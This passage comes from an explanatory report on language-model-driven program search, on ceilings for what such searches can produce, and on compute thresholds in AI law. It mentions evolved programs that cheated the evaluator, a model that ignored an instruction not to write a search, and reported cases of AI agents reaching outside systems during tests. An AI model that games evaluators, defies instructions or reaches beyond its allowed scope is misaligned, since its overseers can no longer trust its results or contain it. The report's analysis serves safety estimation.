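The simplest alternative to evolution is to ask the model for a program many times, without showing it earlier attempts, and keep the best. Researchers usually compare the two methods using the same number of programs. The follow-up by Oved and colleagues found this comparison unfair, because an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and grows during the run. Generating one evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent attempt. A full set of 40 runs used 194 million tokens on average.

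When both methods used the same number of tokens and the cheating programs were excluded, evolution scored at most 5 per cent higher than sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and problem. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it scored 23 to 28 per cent higher. *Simple Baselines Are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

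These results don't show that evolution is useless in general. Oved and colleagues made 8,000 independent attempts per problem, so they could compare the two methods over only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving, while evolution's scores were still rising. On the Heilbronn problem, the last doubling of attempts raised sampling's score by 1.4 per cent. Even if every further doubling did the same, sampling would need about 15 more doublings, or over 30,000 times as many attempts, to close a 23 per cent gap.

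Evolution's advantage over sampling also depended on the model. On the two geometry problems, it was about the same with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as with gpt-5-mini. But on Cloudcast, where evolution had hardly helped gpt-5-mini, it beat sampling by 53 to 59 per cent with Google's gemini-2.5-flash.

### What the base model could already do

A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful answers more likely, enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after such training. They gave each model k attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but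 the base models solved more when k was large. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

This can happen because many attempts make up for a low success rate. A base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training may raise that 1 per cent to 60 per cent on most problems but lower it to zero on a few others. The trained model then solves far more problems on a single attempt, but the base model solves more when both get 256 attempts at each problem.

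Two replies from 2025 dispute the conclusion. *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the base model failed at every attempt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, by Wen, Liu and colleagues, objects to judging attempts by the final answer alone, because a base model sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. When Wen and colleagues counted only attempts with correct reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage.

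Part of the disagreement is about what "could" means. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would write almost any program. If every attempt fails, that shows only that success is rare. A designer needs to know how many attempts a result would take, and a search can greatly change that number.

In each of 16 generations, the search picks one of 32 variants or keeps the parent, which adds at most about 5 bits per generation and about 81 in total. Selection can therefore make a result up to about 2⁸¹ times as likely as the same series of edits with random picks. Using the same 512 calls for independent attempts makes a result at most 512 times as likely as in a single attempt. In principle, then, evolution can reach programs that the base model would practically never write unaided. The measurements suggest that it benefits greatly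 from this on the Heilbronn problem and little on most of the others tried with gpt-5-mini.

### Whose work the budget counts

The number of model calls is a poor guide to what these searches can reach, because the searches depend so heavily on information from outside. The run that jumped from 0.82 to 0.98 did so after 438 generations, by calling an optimisation routine that people had written long before.

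A few words in the prompt can save much of that time. ShinkaEvolve's prompt for circle packing mentions the library that contains this routine, while the prompt for the simple search by Xing and colleagues did not include this hint. With Qwen3 8B, ShinkaEvolve reliably reached a score of 0.95 after 45 generations, and the simple search took 152. The two methods differ in other ways too, but Xing and colleagues think the hint may explain ShinkaEvolve's advantage.

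The model itself contributes far more. With GPT-6 Astra at its low setting, the standard program solved 68.8 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks before any search began. The information limits on closed loops still apply, but the loop starts with everything the model has learned from human writing. The worked estimate includes the compute used to train the model, which makes the budget more realistic but still leaves out the work of the people who wrote the training text and the software libraries.

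A budget ceiling for program search driven by a language model applies only to a specific model, prompt, set of libraries that the programs may call, and number of model calls. Replacing the model with a better one invalidates the ceiling, even if the search and its budget stay the same.

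## A worked estimate, and the compute limits used in law

Most of the bounds so far come from theorems and toy searches. This section applies them to one of the runs that Xing and colleagues documented, in which Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, wrote programs for geometry problems. In each of 64 generations, the model wrote eight variants of the best program so far, for a total of 512 calls. The search kept the old program unless a variant beat it.

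Suppose a designer wants to be 95 per cent confident that such a run has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing a general problem-solver. Here, a general problem-solver is a program that can solve at least half of a set of unfamiliar programming exercises without calling a language model, after someone makes trivial changes to its inputs.

### Selection and feedback

By the selection bound, picking one of eight variants adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per generation, or 192 bits over the run. If keeping the parent counts as a ninth option, the total is 203 bits. To rule out the problem-solver with this bound, the designer would have to show that random picks produce one with a probability below 10⁻⁶³ (1 per cent divided by 2²⁰³), which no experiment could do.

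The model also receives the scores directly, because each prompt contains the current program, its score and a few earlier programs. If the evaluator reports four decimal places, a score between 0 and 1 carries up to 13.3 bits, and 512 scores carry up to about 6,800 bits. Error messages could add more. With that much feedback, the information bound excludes even less.

A bound on single calls is more useful. If the model writes a problem-solver with probability at most p in response to any prompt the run could reach, the whole run produces one with probability at most 512p. The designer needs p to be below about one in 50,000. But the run creates new prompts as it goes, and nobody can test them all in advance.

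The designer can instead repeat the whole run. If 300 independent runs produce no problem-solver, the chance that a run produces one is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Someone would have to examine all 153,600 programs, and the result would hold only for this model, prompt and evaluator.

### Program length and running time

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens for the model, so each token carries at most 17.2 bits. Xing and colleagues gave the model a context window of 40,960 tokens, which has to hold the prompt, the model's reasoning and the new program. A candidate can therefore be at most about 705,000 bits long, or 88 kilobytes. The weights of Qwen3-14B take up about 14 gigabytes at one byte each, roughly 160,000 times as much, so no candidate can contain a copy of a model close to that size.

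A short program could still train a large network while it runs, unless its running time is also limited. Suppose the evaluator stops each program after a minute, on a processor that performs 10¹¹ operations a second. The program then gets 6 × 10¹² operations, about one 500-billionth of the amount used to pretrain Qwen3-14B. Together, the limits on length and time rule out any candidate that stores or trains a model of that kind, provided it cannot load one from elsewhere, but they leave open a problem-solver that needs less code and computation.

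### The evaluator

For circle packing, the evaluator's score has a ceiling. The areas of the 26 circles add up to at most 1, the area of the square. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so it is at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. The evaluator scores a sum of 2.635 as 1, so no valid packing can score above about 1.09, whatever the budget.

This ceiling does not limit what else a program can do. In the point-spreading problem, the evaluator calls a function that takes no input and returns the coordinates of 16 points. A program that returns 32 stored numbers scores as well as one that could solve any problem of this type. Selection therefore neither favours nor removes general programs.

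### The search compared with pretraining

Xing and colleagues count two operations per weight for every token the model reads or writes, excluding parts of the prompt it has already processed. By this count, their simple search with Qwen3-14B had used 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations on point spreading after 418 calls. At the same rate, 512 calls take about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Dividing the calls differently between generations and variants changes the total by less than 15 per cent. As a check, 512 calls that each filled the context window would take 5.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

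Training takes about six operations per weight per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. The Qwen Team pretrained its models on about 36 trillion tokens, so pretraining the 14-billion-weight model took about

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is more than five million times as much as the search. It is also an underestimate of the imported computing, because earlier Qwen models wrote or cleaned up trillions of the training tokens, and the smaller Qwen3 models learned partly from the larger ones. The largest Qwen3 model has 22 billion weights active for each token, so its pretraining took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

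The 300 runs the designer needs would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. An Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for training, could perform that many in under a week at its peak rate. Measuring the ceiling of one fixed search therefore takes little compute compared with building the model it uses.

### Which limit binds

The scores show how much the search added to what the model could do immediately. The starting scores come from two runs that used a smaller Qwen3 model and the same starting programs.

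| Use of the calls | Circle packing | Point spreading |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting program) | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| One generation of 512 variants | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 64 generations of eight | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Best single-run split tried | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 512 calls shared among ten parallel runs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

About 98 per cent of the improvement over the starting program on circle packing, and about 91 per cent on point spreading, needed no feedback between generations. The remaining difference on circle packing is within the margin of error. These shares depend on the scale used to measure improvement, since late gains are usually harder than early ones. Feedback contributed more when measured by the gap to the best published result. On point spreading, it closed about three fifths of the gap that remained without it.

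Ten parallel runs with the same model and the same number of calls did better than the 64-by-8 runs, so the 64-by-8 runs probably stopped at about 0.94 because each had settled on one kind of program.

For the general problem-solver, the binding limit is what the model writes when asked to arrange circles or points. Selection, feedback and program length would all allow far more than the run produced. The designer therefore depends mainly on a property of the imported model that they can learn only by testing it.

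### Starting from random programs

Without a language model, the search could use the same 5.5 × 10¹⁷ operations to mutate and run random 64-byte programs, the size of the toy search's genome. Mutation takes almost no compute, so at a million operations per trial, the search could make about 550 billion trials instead of 512.

Most random programs print no valid arrangement of points and score zero, so selection cannot favor one over another. The first limit is therefore the number of trials multiplied by the fraction of programs that score above zero. If this fraction were as high as the fraction of self-copying programs in the Brainfuck experiments, one in 29 million, random sampling alone would find about 19,000 valid programs. Further progress would depend on whether small changes to a program produce small improvements in the score.

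The time limit now excludes at least one general problem-solver, a very short program that tries all other programs in order of length. It can make fewer than a million attempts in a million operations, so it could find only solutions up to about 19 bits long, or little more than two bytes. People supply only the language and the evaluator, and the search has to find everything else.

### How such an estimate fails

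Any of these estimates can fail because one of its assumptions is wrong. Each kind of failure leaves signs that a designer can look for:

| Failure | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate omits a resource | Programs call a library that nobody counted | The score jumps in one step, and the gain disappears without the library |
| The evaluator is too loose | It accepts overlapping circles | A score exceeds 1.09, or a second checker disagrees |
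| A short program is powerful | A few lines carry out a search of their own | Running time rises while the text hardly grows, and the program also works on other problems |
| The variation operator changes | The provider updates the model, or the search rewrites its own prompt | Old prompts produce a different spread of scores |
| The system is less closed than assumed | A program downloads its answer | Network traffic appears, or a program contains facts that its inputs did not |

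Xing and colleagues report a case that involves both an uncounted resource and a short, powerful program. For circle packing, they asked the model for a program that places each circle directly and told it not to write an iterative search. In one run with the eight-billion-weight model, a program in generation 13 still called a standard optimisation routine, and the score rose from 0.56 to 0.84. The instruction therefore failed to keep out programs that are themselves optimisers in that run.

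Most of these signs appear only after the search has passed the ceiling, so they are more useful for correcting the next estimate than for stopping the current run. It is especially serious if the search reaches outside systems, because the estimate then covers only a small part of the resources involved. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had done this during tests.

### Compute thresholds in law

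Lawmakers also use compute to judge what an AI system might be able to do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, a 2023 presidential order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government has since revoked it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses the same threshold, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

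*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a threshold of this kind as a filter that removes the many models that are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. The threshold therefore implies a rough upper bound, that training with fewer than 10²⁵ operations will rarely produce a dangerous level of capability. Unlike the estimate for a single search, this bound has to hold for every developer and every training method. It is also not tied to a date, although the capability achievable with a given amount of compute keeps rising.

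Heim and Koessler defend thresholds mainly on practical grounds. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Developers can calculate the compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its training data. They cannot easily evade a threshold, because with a given method, using less compute produces a weaker model. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Thresholds also spare small developers, since 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 estimate, and 10²⁶ about $70 million.

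They accept that compute is a very crude proxy. It is imperfectly linked to error, capability and risk, and risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. They would therefore use a compute threshold only to decide which models to examine, and use capability tests to decide what safeguards each one needs.

Hooker (2024) doubts that compute thresholds will work. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. No model in use at the time met the criteria of the American order, which she takes as a sign that such rules are based on beliefs about future models instead of an examination of the harms that existing models cause. Cohere's *The Limits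 of Thresholds*, a briefing that draws on her essay, suggests thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in these rules.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that a false alarm does little harm if crossing a threshold only leads to closer examination. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that registration has little downside beyond some unnecessary paperwork. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well.

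A threshold can also miss a dangerous model that falls below it, and the small burden of false alarms does nothing to reduce that risk. Hooker's objection is strongest on this point, and the evidence since 2024 mostly supports her. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually and proposed updating the thresholds as it did.

### Better algorithms and smaller models

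Genewein and colleagues cite a three- to sixfold yearly fall in the compute required to match an existing model's performance. At that rate, a new model can match a year-old one that took 10²⁵ operations to train with 1.7 to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The pretraining compute of Qwen3-14B falls within that range. After two years, the required compute would be between 3 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

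Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar methods used after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. But these methods add little to the total compute used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. The preamble to the EU law counts the compute used for such methods and for generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, because developers may fine-tune one model many times and would have to repeat the measurement each time.

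A developer can also train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, points out that this may not avoid the EU rules, because they also let regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators. Using these indicators makes the law less dependent on compute, but it requires the kind of capability test that the threshold was meant to postpone.

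Lowering the threshold each year would keep it closer to a fixed level of capability but would also cover many more models. Even if the threshold doesn't change, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Under a fixed threshold, regulators can therefore miss capable models and still have more models to examine than they can handle.

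### Search after training

A trained model can achieve more without further training compute if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts or runs an evolutionary search. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU law, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none attaches any duty to compute used after training. It suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. The paper presents this as a possibility rather than a measured result.

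The size of the effect varies widely. The search with evolving reviewers gained about 13 percentage points on DeepSWE, while feedback between generations added almost nothing on circle packing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute during use could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. It also notes that gains level off with existing methods, so running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of the extra compute.

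Adding this compute to the training total would not solve the problem. Qwen3-14B is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations below the EU threshold, and a run of 512 calls uses 5.5 × 10¹⁷, so reaching the threshold would take almost 13 million runs. A single run that produced something dangerous would barely change the total. A separate limit on use would require checking what each user does with the model, which is much harder than checking one training run.

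Searches are also becoming affordable to more people. Genewein and colleagues cite studies which found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score through a commercial service fell by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. At those rates, a search that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 to $200 a year from now.

Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training. He rates the technology behind fifteen of them as already in commercial use, but none as adequate against a well-equipped state that runs the model itself. Many depend on a provider that can see the requests. Anyone can download Qwen3-14B and run the 512-call search without a provider to count the operations. One A100 working at its peak rate could complete the search in about half an hour.
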